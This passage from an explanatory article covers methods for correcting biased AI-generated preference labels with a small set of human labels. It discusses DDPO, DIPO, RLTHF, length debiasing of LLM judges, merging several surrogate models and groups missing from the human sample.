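For pairs of a single kind, this is the same as the email calculation. The average loss is log(1 + e^m) − share × m, where m is A's lead and share is the proportion of labels favouring A. The correction lowers the share from 62% to 54%, so the model learns a lead of 0.16 points instead of 0.49.

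Simply adding the human labels to the training set does much less. Pooling 10,000 AI labels that favour A 62% of the time with 400 human labels that favour it 52% of the time gives a combined set that favours A 61.6% of the time. Lowering that to 53% would take 90,000 human labels. Pooling only adds a little more data, whereas DDPO uses the human labels to measure an error and removes it from all the AI labels.

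If the answers in the human-labelled pairs come from a different model, w corrects for the difference. Suppose 40% of the answers in the AI-labelled data are lists, but only 20% of those in the human-labelled data are. Each list in the human-labelled data then counts double, so a pair of lists gets a weight of 4. In practice the weights depend on the probabilities of whole texts, which can differ enormously between models. If one model gives each of an answer's 200 tokens (words or parts of words) a 5% higher probability than the other, the ratio for that answer is about 17,000. If the human-labelled data contain no lists, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

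The theory therefore assumes that these ratios are bounded, that the Bradley–Terry model holds, and that the language model isn't too flexible. The last assumption is needed because when a person prefers A and the surrogate prefers B, the correction to the loss is −w × m, which keeps falling as m grows. A model that can memorise individual pairs could lower its loss without limit by growing more certain about the pairs on which people and the surrogate disagree.

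### A second method without Bradley–Terry

Xia and colleagues' second method, DIPO, directly estimates how often people would prefer the model's answers to the starting model's. During training, the model writes new answers and the surrogate compares them with the starting model's to estimate a win rate. DIPO then calculates the surrogate's average error on the human-labelled pairs, weighting the pairs to resemble the new answers, and subtracts that error from the win rate. It adjusts the model to raise this corrected win rate.

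This removes the need for Bradley–Terry, though DIPO has to generate and judge new answers throughout training. DIPO may misestimate people's preferences or the source of the human-labelled answers, but the theoretical limit on lost performance includes these two errors only as a product, so their combined effect is small if either one is small.

The proof that DIPO is more precise than human labels alone assumes that the surrogate's error shrinks towards zero as the samples grow. A surrogate with a fixed bias towards flattery doesn't meet this condition. The correction can still remove that bias, but the theorem no longer guarantees that adding AI labels makes the estimate more precise than using the human sample alone.

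### What the experiments tested

In most of the experiments, Xia and colleagues simulated the surrogate by randomly reversing 40% of the correct labels. They then restored the correct label for a random 20% of the pairs. They trained small models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, summarise forum posts or reply to a user. The figures are win rates against the starting model for the film reviews and against reference texts for the other tasks. Where the study tested two temperatures, the figures are for the lower one.

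| Task and method | Source of the "human" labels | Uncorrected mix | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, DDPO | GPT-4o-mini | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries, DDPO | People | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue, DDPO | People | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue with a weak model's labels, DDPO | Qwen3-30B | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |
| Film reviews, DIPO | GPT-4o-mini | 79.9% | 87.4% | 96.4% |
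| Summaries, DIPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 66.2% | 71.7% | 85.3% |
| Dialogue, DIPO | Qwen3-1.7B | 57.2% | 60.3% | 64.8% |
| Summaries with another model's labels, DIPO | gpt-oss-20b | 77.6% | 79.0% | 84.3% |

The correction beat the uncorrected mix in every test, and DDPO came close to the result obtained when all labels were correct. But people supplied the "human" labels in only two of the eight tests, and language models or a sentiment classifier evaluated all the results.

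Random reversal is also the wrong kind of error for testing these methods, because it doesn't favour long answers, flattery or any group of people. Only the fourth and eighth tests used another model's real labels, which can contain systematic errors, and in both tests a language model stood in for the humans. These two tests are the best evidence that the correction works on real disagreements, but they don't show that it brings a model closer to people's preferences.

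The published comparisons also lack a model trained only on the correct 20% of labels. With 40% of the AI labels wrong, such a model might have done just as well. Under these conditions, using the full correction to estimate a simple proportion near 50% would give about 1.5 times the variance of using the human labels alone. A variant called DIPO+, which gives the human-labelled data extra weight, did better than DIPO in all four tests and raised the first summary result from 71.7% to 77.6%. This would be expected if the full correction gave too much weight to the AI labels.

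### Sending selected pairs to people

People can also relabel just the pairs that the surrogate probably got wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model on a language model's labels for all the pairs, then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label. The method keeps the labels at the top of the ranking and automatically reverses those at the very bottom, where the reward model strongly disagrees. People label pairs from just above that bottom region. The method then trains a new reward model on the improved labels and repeats the process.

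On one dataset of dialogues and one of summaries, this gave labels about as accurate as full human annotation with 6–7% of the human work. But the method finds labels that conflict with the surrogate's general pattern, so it can miss errors that fit the pattern. If the surrogate consistently prefers lists, the reward model learns to prefer them too, and pairs in which a list wrongly won look especially trustworthy. People would see these pairs only in a check of the trusted region, which covers less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks, and a group making up 5% of the data would get about five of them.

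Trying to select the most informative pairs may not help. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Four methods of selecting the most informative comments for labelling had no reliable advantage over random selection.

Their study is also evidence that a good surrogate may need little correction. Classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from GPT-5.2 did better on a human-labelled test than those trained on 3,800 human labels, at about a tenth of the cost. But this advantage depended on the prompt. When asked one overall question, GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of the comments as hostile. When the prompt first asked whether the comment was about immigrants or immigration, and then whether it was negative, the share fell to 21.8%. Only the second prompt gave the advantage,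 and the researchers needed human labels to discover this.

A developer can combine targeted selection with an unbiased correction by giving every pair a known chance of being labeled by a person. Suppose the surrogate has low confidence on 500 of 10,000 pairs. People label half of those and 2% of the rest, or about 440 pairs. Each human label then counts twice if it is on a low-confidence pair and 50 times if it is on a high-confidence pair. The correction therefore still accounts for mistakes the surrogate makes with high confidence, although the 190 or so labels with a weight of 50 make the result noisier. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) derives the best selection rule for a given budget in a related problem, and a matching estimator.

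### Subtracting the effect of length or format

If the developer already suspects a particular bias, it seems natural to add that feature to the Bradley–Terry model and subtract its effect:

score = quality + c × length

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that comparisons by the surrogate can't reveal c if each answer has its own unknown quality. Lowering c by any amount and adding that amount to the answers' quality for each unit of length leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Long answers may win because the surrogate is biased toward length or because they are better. In experiments, up to 26 times as many comparisons still gave no information about which explanation was right.

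Software that reports a value for c therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. When Xu, Zeng and colleagues used human labels to correct GPT-4o-mini's choices, its agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on a set of pairs designed so that the worse answer looked attractive. Agreement hardly changed on ordinary pairs. But when a correction was made without human labels on summaries where people had scored longer texts higher, the share of the best summaries identified fell from 52% to 43%.

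They propose two remedies. In the first, the developer collects a few trusted labels and applies the correction only if the corrected scores agree with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted labels, no harmful correction passed this test in their experiments, but even with 40, only 59% of the useful ones passed. In the second, the developer shows the surrogate short and long versions of the same content. Quality then cancels out, so the developer can estimate c.

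The second remedy measures the surrogate's whole preference for length, but people may share some of that preference. In the earlier example, a list added 0.5 points to the surrogate's score and 0.4 to people's. Subtracting the full 0.5 would leave the labels less favourable to lists than people are. The correction should remove only the extra 0.1, and measuring that difference requires human choices.

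Newer models may need less correction. Of fifteen judges, five cheaper ones improved substantially after correction for wordiness, while most of the stronger ones already ranked the answers perfectly. Several of those results come from only one to three sets of answers. In *Judging the Judges*, attempts to reduce various biases produced significant gains in only five combinations of model and strategy. The largest gain was 11.5 points for Claude, while GPT-4o had no clear gain. For any model, a control for length does not correct for flattery, stereotypes or any other feature it omits.

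### Combining several surrogates

Developers can also have several language models label the pairs and then merge the labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) did this to limit the bias of any single model, and also showed the models similar pairs that people had already labelled. Merging works well if the models make different mistakes. For example, if some favour long answers and others favour short ones, these biases may cancel out.

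Taking a majority vote among models doesn't cancel the mistakes they share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% by chance. In a more recent test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87%. A majority vote of its fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but there was no way to tell from the votes which one to trust.

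Forecasting questions have correct answers, unlike most preferences. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If k models have errors of equal size with correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves a share r + (1 − r)/k of a single model's error variance. With r = 0.77, averaging three models leaves 85% of that variance, and averaging an unlimited number leaves 77%. Forecasts may exaggerate how much models share errors, because a surprising event makes everyone who thought it unlikely wrong in the same direction.

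Majority voting can strengthen a leaning that the surrogates share. Suppose 45% of older donors prefer a formal email, but each of three surrogates picks it for them 80% of the time. Even if the surrogates' choices are otherwise independent, the majority picks the formal email about 90% of the time. Human labels can reveal this gap, and the developer can then correct the merged labels in the same way as a single surrogate's labels.

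### Groups missing from the human sample

Applying the same correction to everyone can fix the average but leave the estimate wrong for each group. In the example of the 600 donors, the surrogate's shift was zero for younger donors, −20 points for older ones and −4 points overall. Adding 4 points for everyone corrects the overall estimate, but makes it 4 points too high for younger donors and leaves it 16 points too low for older ones.

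Estimating a separate correction for each group works if each group has enough human labels. If no older donors took part, their correction can't be estimated. The surrogate makes no errors on the younger donors in the sample, so the correction from that sample is zero and the estimate for older donors stays 20 points too low. The confidence interval doesn't reflect this error, because it describes only the population that the sample came from. Using younger donors' answers to correct the estimate for older donors assumes that the surrogate misjudges both groups equally, which is what the developer needs to check.

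The weights in DDPO don't help either, because they adjust for differences between the answers in the two datasets and contain no information about the people who compared the answers. A dataset labelled entirely by younger people gets the same weights as one labelled by a cross-section of the population.

Correcting the labels is harder still when people's preferences affect whether they respond. Song and colleagues found that every method they tested, including the one that used only the human labels, was biased when the chance that an outcome was missing depended on the outcome itself. Suppose 55% of older donors prefer the personal email, but only 10% of those donors answer the survey, compared with 20% of those who prefer the formal one. Then 38% of the older respondents prefer the personal email. A surrogate's estimate of 35% would look nearly right, although it is 20 points too low.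 Giving older respondents more weight can't fix this. The charity would have to get answers from some of the donors who ignored the survey.
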